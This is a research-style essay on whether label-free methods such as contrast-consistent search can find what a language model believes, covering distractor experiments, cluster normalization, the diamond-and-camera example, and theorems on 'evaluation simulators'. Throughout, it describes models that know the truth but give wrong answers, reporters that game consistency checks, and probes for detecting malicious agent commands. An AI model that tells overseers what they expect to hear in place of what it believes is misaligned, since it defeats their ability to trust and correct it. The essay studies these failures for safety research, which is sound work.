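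It isn't obvious why this happens, because both texts in a pair end in the same added word, and a feature that both texts share should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it by combinations of features. Suppose that one activation depends on the answer and the added word together:

| End of the text | Activation |
|---|---|
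| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The feature averages 0 over all the "positive" texts and over all the "negative" ones, so subtracting these averages doesn't change it. Its two values within each pair are exact opposites, which the CCS loss rewards, and the sign of the first value shows which word was added. Truth has the same form in this task. It combines the answer with the tone of the review, since "positive" is right for a favourable review and wrong for an unfavourable one. The loss has no term that favours one combination over the other.

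Real data rarely contains anything as crude as a random word. In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and stated her opinion of each review, which the researchers chose at random. On Chinchilla and T5, one mention of her opinion was enough for the methods to predict it instead of the sentiment. On the instruction-trained T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion about five times. All these models are old, and the experiments can't show how prominent truth is in current ones.

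Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probe may not be tracking Alice's opinion. Her opinion and the proposed answer use the same two words, so a direction that marks whether the opinion and the answer match would produce the same result. The direction might also mark the answer expected next, since the prompt describes a world in which everyone copies Alice. The experiment shows that the probes missed the sentiment, but it doesn't show that they found a belief.

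The third experiment avoids the matching words. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and the prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers. She answered correctly except when the topic was companies, which she refused to choose because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't include her answer for the final text. Half of the texts were about companies and the rest were about thirteen other topics. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

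Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three smaller models. With Mistral 7B, no probe predicted Alice's errors, and PCA was right about every company. The model's own replies did follow Alice, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. The probes therefore found the right answer when the model no longer gave it, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that a small model doesn't represent Alice's attitude prominently enough for a probe to pick it up instead of the truth. If so, the problem could get worse with larger models, though comparing a few models can't establish that.

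### The same question in different words

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the prompt without adding a distractor. They asked whether proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions were true or false. One version of the prompt began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths, and another attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain question and better with either addition, especially for PCA and k-means. The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't be so sensitive to wording.

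Laurito and colleagues thought that TruthfulQA had too many ambiguous questions, and found that their results on it varied too much for any conclusion. They repeated the test on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, with Mistral 7B:

| Prompt | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| With instructions | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| With instructions to Professor Smith | 76% | 79% | 81% |

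The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the wording affected how prominent the truth was rather than whether the activations contained it. The instructions could therefore be a useful way to make truth stand out, but we only know they helped because CommonClaim has labels. Someone without labels would have three sets of answers and no good way to choose between them.

### Probes that detected the word "not"

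Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS without adding distractors to the prompt, unlike the experiments described so far. They trained CCS probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B, using simple statements about science and companies together with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the statements in each group were true.

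| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain statements | Average output for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

All three losses are far below 0.20, the lowest a probe can reach if it ignores the texts, yet accuracy is close to chance. In two of the layers, the probe had learned whether the sentence contained a negation, and in the third it had learned some other feature unrelated to truth.

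Subtracting the average activations should have prevented this. It may have failed because these probes had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so they could use differences between the two groups of texts that remain when the averages are equal. A linear probe can't do that so easily. But Levinstein and Herrmann report that they tried a variety of methods and got similar results.

Supervised probes also had trouble with negation. After training on labelled statements about other subjects, they classified 81–83% of plain scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones, which is worse than chance. Whatever they had learned therefore correlated with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. Adding the plain scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated scientific statements only to 53–60%.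 A probe can therefore learn the wrong feature even from correct labels if the labelled examples are too similar.

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a general argument that coherence can't single out truth. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed add up to 1. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed", so countless alternatives to truth also satisfy the negation rule.

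This argument applies only to alternatives that treat the two texts in a pair differently. Suppose a probe gave each text the probability that it is both true and commonly believed. For an obscure truth that hardly anybody believes, both texts would get 0, and the consistency loss would be 1. To avoid that, the probe would have to apply one standard to the first text and the opposite standard to the second. "The answer that most people would choose" doesn't have this problem, because it picks exactly one text from each pair. Whether a larger set of constraints could exclude it depends on how models represent other people's beliefs.

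### Stress tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues looked for distractors in more realistic data. They tested prompting methods, including bootstrapping, as well as probes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first test, the model saw two solutions to a maths problem and had to say whether the first was more correct. When the researchers added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense of one solution made a difference of 2 points or less. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

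The second test used LIAR, a dataset of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods tracked it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, all of them except ensembles of PCA directions still matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. This is probably partly because many of the statements are hard to check, so a small model may encode a claim's political leaning but not whether it is true.

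A third test used comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting agreed with the toxicity labels at least about as well as with the explicitness labels.

Canavan and colleagues infer from these results that political leaning and toxicity are the more salient features. That is reasonable, but it would be circular to then explain the same results by salience. Farquhar and colleagues have more direct evidence. In their plots, the activations differ more between "Banana" and "Shed" than between positive and negative sentiment.

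### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

People who search for rare events, such as an AI agent acting maliciously, will have mostly innocent examples to train on. Besides varying the balance of the maths problems, Canavan and colleagues tried a more realistic case with sequences of ten computer commands. In some sequences, an AI agent only did its assigned task, and in others it also downloaded and ran malware.

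Results were poor whether 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that trained on the commands had an AUROC above 0.75. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that performance was already low with balanced data because of distractors such as answer length. Imbalance in the commands couldn't affect a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers, because it didn't train on the commands. That probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight Llama, but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

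The dataset also has its own distractor, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A classifier could score well by recognizing the weaker model's commands, so even the good results may overstate how well a method detects malice.

The last test mixed maths solutions with claims about political questions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured the share of the variance in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions, weighting the two kinds of question equally. This share would be close to 100% if all the political claims scored near the middle, and 50% if the scores for both kinds were equally spread out.

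No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the two kinds of question had the same average score, a share of 60% would mean the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores. The methods' scores were nearly as confident on politics as on arithmetic.

CCS learned to tell maths questions from political ones, which is a coherent way to sort them but doesn't help answer them. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths questions but marked all the liberal answers to the political ones as correct. One would expect this from a search for labels that predict one another, since "liberal answers are right" is an easy pattern for a model to continue. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of question is unrealistic. But a real set of hard questions will probably include some that the model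 can't answer, and a user would want to know which ones.

### Removing the distractor

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training a probe. Their method, cluster normalization, has three steps:

1. Average the two lists of activations in each pair. The average keeps what both texts share, such as the word "Banana", and loses most of what distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one.
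2. Sort the questions into clusters by these averages.
3. Subtract the average activations separately within each cluster, for the texts with the first answer and for those with the second.

In the earlier example, all the "positive" texts in the Banana cluster have an activation of 1 and all the "negative" ones have −1. Subtracting each group's average leaves 0 for both, which removes the distractor. Subtracting averages over the whole dataset did not remove it.

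The researchers tested the method on film reviews with Mistral 7B:

| Method | Random words | Random words, with clusters | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | – | 85% | – |

Clustering produces large gains for random words, though both methods are still well below the supervised probe. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but not PCA. It made no difference to the tests of prompt wording, which contained no distractor to remove. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, accuracy didn't improve much, perhaps because the professor names a different number in every problem, so the prompts don't cluster neatly by whom the professor agrees with.

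The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs further study. It could fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so their average reflects the review's tone, which determines the right answer. If the tone stood out enough to form its own clusters, every "positive" text in the favourable cluster would be true. Subtracting the average of those texts would then remove the truth just as it removes "Banana", because the method can't distinguish an irrelevant feature of the question from the one that determines the answer.

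### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues had two other ideas. The first is that even if the most prominent direction isn't truth, one of the others may be, so combining many directions could work better than using any single one. They combined 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or PCA directions. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed the sign of any probe that disagreed with the existing group on more than half of the questions.

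An ensemble of PCA directions works like a vote, so a distractor that affects many of the directions can decide the outcome. Ensembles were the only methods to favour factual correctness over political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't avoid the toxicity distractor in the news comments.

The second idea is to use labeled easy questions to decide which pattern in the hard data is truth. One method trained a probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on comparisons of numbers. Another weighted each direction in an ensemble by its AUROC on the easy questions. The weights rise steeply with AUROC, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about twenty times as much as one with 0.6.

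A few easy labels should rule out crude distractors. A direction that detects "Banana" will be right about half the time on comparisons of numbers, so it gets little weight. But easy labels can't rule out a feature that agrees with truth on all the easy questions, such as popular opinion, because nearly everyone knows which of two numbers is larger. Labels from one narrow subject may also favour a direction that works only for that subject, like the supervised probes that failed on negations.

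The combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but none did so reliably across the tests. The probe trained only on easy labels, without using coherence, had the best score on the malicious commands. One combined method, an ensemble of PCA directions weighted by easy labels, was among the worst at ranking the maths solutions when the data also contained political claims.

### Why nobody may notice

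Developers ordinarily discover that a classifier has learned the wrong thing by checking it against labels. These methods are for cases without labels, and their scores don't reveal the mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann's worst probes had an almost perfect loss, and the loss of the Banana probes alone gave no reason to prefer those that found the sentiment.

Some checks don't require labels. One is to train many probes from different random starts and see whether they give the same answers. On Chinchilla, this would have flagged the problems with random words and with companies, where the CCS probes disagreed. It would have missed the problem with Alice's stated opinion, because the probes agreed on wrong answers. Another check is to compare answers across several wordings of the prompt. Disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which wording to trust, and agreement is weak evidence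 if the distractor is in the data rather than in the prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend a different check, which is to insert a known distractor, such as a random word or an opinion, and see whether the method follows it. This catches methods that are easily distracted, but the examiner has to think of the distractor. Data can also contain natural distractors, and examiners are unlikely to test for patterns that people can't see.

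Testing a method on a labeled benchmark and then using it elsewhere has a similar weakness. Most benchmarks have balanced data, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth, so results on them may be too optimistic. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method could instead have learned to flag long transcripts, and people might not find out until something had gone badly wrong. They recommend testing new methods on datasets with the difficulties expected in real use, but warn that a method that passes their tests could still fail because of a difficulty they didn't foresee.

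## Can coherence separate what a model believes from what it expects people to believe?

Researchers can test whether a label-free method follows a distractor they have thought of, such as a professor's opinion or an added word. Popular opinion is harder to deal with because it agrees with the truth on most questions and is nearly as coherent. A language model also has to represent popular opinion, since predicting what people write depends on predicting what they think. A method that searches a model for coherent answers could therefore return what people believe. It would be right on most questions, and nobody would notice its errors on the rest.

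### Three claims about the tongue

Many people have learned that each taste has its own part of the tongue. In fact, every part that has taste buds detects every taste. Here are three claims on the subject:

- *A.* The tongue has separate regions for different tastes.
- *B.* Only the tip of the tongue detects sweetness.
- *C.* Every region of the tongue detects every taste.

If B is true, then A is true, and A and C can't both be true. Of the eight ways to label the claims, four obey both rules:

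| A | B | C | What the labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | The facts |
| true | true | false | The popular belief |
| true | false | false | Separate regions, with sweetness not confined to the tip |
| false | false | false | No separate regions, but some places miss some tastes |

The rules give no reason to prefer the first row to the second. Using credences doesn't help either, since credences of 0.8 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.1 in C also satisfy both rules. A CCS probe that answers yes to A and B and no to C can have a loss of zero, the same as a probe that gets all three right.

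More checks on these claims and their logical combinations wouldn't separate what the model believes from what it expects people to believe, because the popular belief describes a world that might have existed and so is also logically consistent.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) contains the best-known statement of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage also looks good if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a screen in front of the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out what the robber did.

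So the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- *The direct translator* finds where the predictor places the diamond and puts that into words.
- *The human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the footage, and says that.

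The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, so the training score doesn't favour either. If people mislabel some training cases, the score favours the simulator. With three wrong labels in a hundred, a perfect translator scores 97 and a simulator that copies the mistakes scores 100.

Checking the reporter's answers about a single scene for coherence doesn't help. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft, and that the camera will show the diamond 99% of the time if there is no theft and 5% of the time if there is one. When the footage shows the diamond, the chance of a theft falls to

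0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.6%

The simulator therefore answers that the diamond is safe with probability 99.4% and stolen with probability 0.6%. If the predictor has inferred that there is a screen in front of the camera, the translator might give 2% and 98%. Each pair adds up to 100%. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person reasons from a single probability distribution over everything in the scene, so all the simulator's answers about the scene will obey the laws of probability.

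Christiano and colleagues therefore consider comparing answers across scenes. Two scenes might have almost the same plan and footage, except that in one of them the screen tears and reveals the robber. The simulator reports a theft only in that scene, which should make people suspicious. If the examiner picks the scenes at random, a dishonest reporter can't know which of its other answers it will have to match. It would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible scenes, and telling the truth might be easier. They mention a similar result in complexity theory, where a weak examiner can verify much more by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

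*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* objects that a reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what a predictor knows, can learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks people are able to apply. The report suggests that a way to cheat like this probably always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People choosing between consistent stories usually also rely on a preference for simple theories that have worked before. Cheating may also take little computation. The amount depends mostly on how people understand the world, whereas the computation needed to translate the predictor's knowledge into honest answers may grow with the predictor's size, so cheating could take less computation when the predictor is large enough.

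They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give the translator a large advantage. They also count a method as failing if they can think of one plausible case that defeats it, so a method that fails by this standard might still work on the models people actually build.

### A theorem about feedback

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of variables with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for an AI's decisions and rewards. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. For example, an AI that thinks rain is unlikely and forecasts a dry day is honest even if it rains. They prove that for a capable enough AI with enough information, the honest answers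 are exactly the truthful ones. This suggests that rewarding true answers could make an AI honest.

Two further theorems show how this can fail. They concern "robustly capable" agents, meaning agents that choose the best possible policy however the environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answers rather than its own. The researchers call such an agent an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator could be a program instead of a person. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training can still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label all the training code correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder code. An agent that predicts correctness and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict would then earn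 the same reward in training, but give different answers on code with bugs the engineer would miss.

The second theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how often it will. It covers training methods that don't favor one agent over another that is equally capable. Adding a consistency score to the reward doesn't seem to avoid the problem, because the result behind the theorem applies to any objective that two diverging goals satisfy equally well in training. A consistency score is such an objective if the simulator's answers are coherent. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model or that favor simpler or faster reporters. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this will hold for advanced systems and consider the mismatch a central difficulty.

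### How many features behave like truth?

Contrast-consistent search does look inside the model. Collin Burns, who led the work on it, accepted that it might find what people would say instead of what the model thinks. Burns even guessed that the feature it found in the models of 2022 was roughly "what a human would say is true". But in December of that year Burns argued that the two could be told apart in stronger models:

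1. Suppose a model reads a series of questions too hard for people, each followed by the correct answer. The best way to predict the next answer is to work out the correct one, so a capable model will represent whether claims are true.
2. Few other features that behave like truth are useful enough for a model to represent all the time. It often helps to know whether a claim is true, and whether people think so. It rarely helps to know whether Bill Gates thinks so.
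3. Researchers can list these features by repeating the search, each time looking for a coherent feature that is uncorrelated with those they already have.
4. Picking the right one then takes very little information. Two candidates require one yes-or-no fact, and 1,024 candidates require ten.

Burns suggested separating the model's beliefs from its predictions of human beliefs without labels, by asking questions on which people have no opinion. A feature that tracks human belief should then give probabilities near 50%, while one that tracks the model's own belief should be confident if the model knows the answer. People are often confident and wrong, but the researcher can choose questions that baffle them. A more practical difficulty is that a CCS probe's confidence may mean little, as Fry and colleagues found.

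The second step has attracted the most criticism. A model trained on human writing can imitate many kinds of writer, so it may represent what anarchists, liberals and religious conservatives would each think of a claim. There could be hundreds of these views, and they overlap with one another and with the truth in complicated ways. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probes followed a fictional expert's opinion, and they expect that more sophisticated methods will also pick up "simulations" of what others know.

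The number of candidates can also be very large. Suppose a model stores its claims in 30 groups, such as claims about vaccines and claims about taxes, with a separate direction in its activations for each group. A probe can combine the 30 directions and give each one either sign. That makes 2³⁰ combinations, over a billion, and every one of them gives a claim and its negation opposite values. This is a problem for Burns's third step, since a search with probes can return any of these combinations, whether or not the model uses them. It doesn't refute the second step, which is about features that the model itself computes and uses, because the model's finite number of weights limits how many of those there can be.

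The number of candidates matters less than how closely they resemble the truth. A candidate that disagrees with the truth on half of all questions has about a one in a million chance of getting 20 random questions all right, so 20 known answers would almost certainly eliminate all 1,023 rivals of this kind. Popular opinion might disagree with the truth on only 2% of questions. It would then have a 13% chance of getting 100 random questions all right, and it would get every easy question right however many there were.

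### Would people's inconsistency give the simulator away?

People contradict themselves. If a model reproduces those contradictions when it represents their beliefs, strict consistency checks might distinguish those beliefs from its own. A very capable model also benefits more from removing contradictions in the beliefs it relies on than in the views it only imitates.

Whether the checks work depends partly on what the simulator represents. Suppose it represents what most people believe, and each person is consistent. The simulator will then never violate a rule that connects two claims. If most people accepted A and most accepted an incompatible claim C, the two majorities would overlap, so at least one person would accept both and be inconsistent.

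Coherence rules that relate three claims can detect a model that answers with what most people believe. Suppose a third of people believe both that vitamin C cures colds and that cold weather causes them, a third believe only the first claim, and a third believe only the second. Two thirds accept each claim, but only one third accept both. A model that gives the majority answer would therefore accept each claim and reject their conjunction, which is a contradiction. However, a model that reports the share of believers would give 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. These numbers obey the conjunction rule, because an average of several people's coherent credences is itself coherent.

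More of the checks could work if individual people are inconsistent. Suppose a fourth claim, D, says that sugar on the side of the tongue tastes sweet, which contradicts B's claim that only the tip detects sweetness. Somebody who learned the taste map at school might accept B from memory and D from experience, and a faithful simulation of this person would fail the test. The test would detect this inconsistency only if it included D, so a large and varied set of claims is much better than a small one.

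Coherence tests have trouble with a simulator that reports what people would believe if they removed their contradictions. It can drop B, which brings it closer to the truth, or drop D, which leaves the popular belief intact and coherent. The human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues is already consistent, because it draws all its answers about a scene from one probability distribution.

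Pretraining gives a model little reason to simulate human beliefs without contradictions, because people write down their contradictions and a good predictor of text has to reproduce them. Strict coherence checks may therefore be quite informative about a base model. They may be less informative about a model trained to pass them, since a simulator of human beliefs will score better if it drops its contradictions, whether the claims it drops are true or false.

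### Models that make mistakes for Bob

These arguments would be easier to judge with a model that knows the right answer and systematically gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight open models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. When the name is Bob, models trained on addition accept the correct total with its first digit raised by one, and models trained on capitals accept the largest city in a region as its capital.

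The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's reply would make Bob's mistakes. A probe that had found what the model knows would go on giving the right answer. They measured the result as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

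The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers ranks true claims above false ones. The ceiling is how well a probe trained on correct answers does on Alice's prompts. For hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

The best probe, a supervised one that used both texts of each contrast pair, recovered 89% of the gap when the questions were equally difficult in both settings. The table shows a harder test, in which the probes were evaluated on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions and most were trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's.

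| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| PCA on the pair differences | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| PCA on the pair differences | All, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The 75% figure corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, and the 15% figure to about 0.58, which is not far above guessing. CCS and PCA used labels only to decide which of their two groups was the true one.

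The drop in the last two rows weakens the main argument for methods without labels, which is that they can train on questions nobody can answer. Here the extra questions lowered performance. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". CCS did well only when it trained exclusively on prompts in which the model answered easy questions honestly, and a person has to choose those prompts. Varying the wording of the prompts also lowered performance. With ten or more templates on Mistral 7B, CCS and PCA recovered −1% and 6% of the gap, while the supervised probe still recovered 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct reversed most of this loss.

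CCS and PCA did have the advantage of rarely switching to Bob's answers. When they did badly on Bob's prompts, they had usually done badly on Alice's too. The supervised probes did switch in the model's later layers, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe worked nearly as well as at its best layer. They also tried to detect when the model had stopped telling the truth, without using examples of untruthful answers. They recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on new prompts were by comparison. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

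These results show that a model can retain the right answer while giving the wrong one, but they are much weaker evidence about the human simulator. Bob's mistakes are simple rules that light fine-tuning added to a model that had already learned the facts. More importantly, a well-informed person would answer these questions about sums and capital cities correctly, so a probe that had found that person's answers instead of the truth would have recovered just as much of the gap.

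### What would make a belief the model's own?

So far I have treated "what the model believes" as if it had a clear meaning. People show what they believe by what they do, and economists can draw out their credences by paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method suits a language model, which can't spend money and may not have preferences. They propose to look for a representation inside the model that plays the role of belief, and give four standards for recognising one:

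- *Accuracy.* It is right about most of the things that the model should know.
- *Coherence.* It obeys logic or probability, also for compound claims, and gives the same verdict on a claim in different words.
- *Uniformity.* It has the same form in every subject, so a method that reads it for geography also works for arithmetic.
- *Use.* The model relies on it in deciding what to output.

A model can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree. The same is true of people, whose beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. If nothing in a model meets the standards reasonably well, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to say that the model has beliefs.

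Accuracy and coherence don't rule out the human simulator, which tracks what the model expects people to believe. Testing accuracy requires settled, unambiguous claims, which leaves out most of philosophy, economics and predictions about the future. On settled claims, the truth coincides with what the scientific community accepts. The simulator can also be uniform across subjects, since people have opinions about all of them.

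That leaves use, which one can test by changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes. But a model that predicts human writing constantly uses what people believe, so changing its representation of popular opinion about the tongue would also change its continuation of a 1970s schoolbook. The test can separate the model's own belief from its representation of popular opinion only on a task where fact and opinion lead to different outputs. In the vault, the predictor needs the diamond's real location to work out what a guard will find when he opens the case. Similarly, one could ask a language model to predict the results of a taste experiment and of an opinion poll about taste, and see which representation affects which prediction. A feature that affects the prediction for the experiment but not for the poll is a much better candidate for the model's own belief.

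### Evidence from outside

Coherence can narrow down the candidates for what a model believes, but choosing among those that remain takes other evidence. Labelled easy questions are the easiest such evidence to collect. They eliminate crude distractors but not the human simulator, which gives the answers people would give, because people get easy questions right.

Observed outcomes can separate what a model believes from what it expects people to believe. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and nobody could check their answer until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues use this example to show how a hidden fact can become observable. Forecasts can be checked in the same way, because the election takes place or the share price moves regardless of what people expected.

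If a researcher already has the candidate features, a handful of outcomes can be enough to choose between them. When two features disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If one feature is right on 80% of these questions, it will be ahead after eleven outcomes about 99% of the time. This supports Burns's view that the last step needs little extra information. But the outcomes have to come from questions on which the features disagree, and the feature that does better on questions that are answered quickly might not be the best one for questions that are never answered.

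People who arrange an outcome can also label it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that somebody operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer will get a low score. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, will do as well as the translator, and will fail only when the AI exploits something no person understands.

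A third kind of evidence comes from questions that people get wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports good results on common misconceptions, but ground truth leaked into that experiment. Even without the leak, the results would be weak evidence against a human simulator, because well-informed people have already corrected these misconceptions and their corrections are in the model's training text. A model simulating a physiologist, for example, would reject the taste map of the tongue, even though a model simulating an ordinary person would accept it.

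The experts' own mistakes are stronger evidence. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was right where some of the experts' solutions were wrong. A system that only predicted what the experts would say should have repeated at least some of their errors. The experts could confirm that the model was right because they could recheck the calculations step by step. For a question with no derivation to check and no outcome to wait for, they would probably have kept marking the model wrong.
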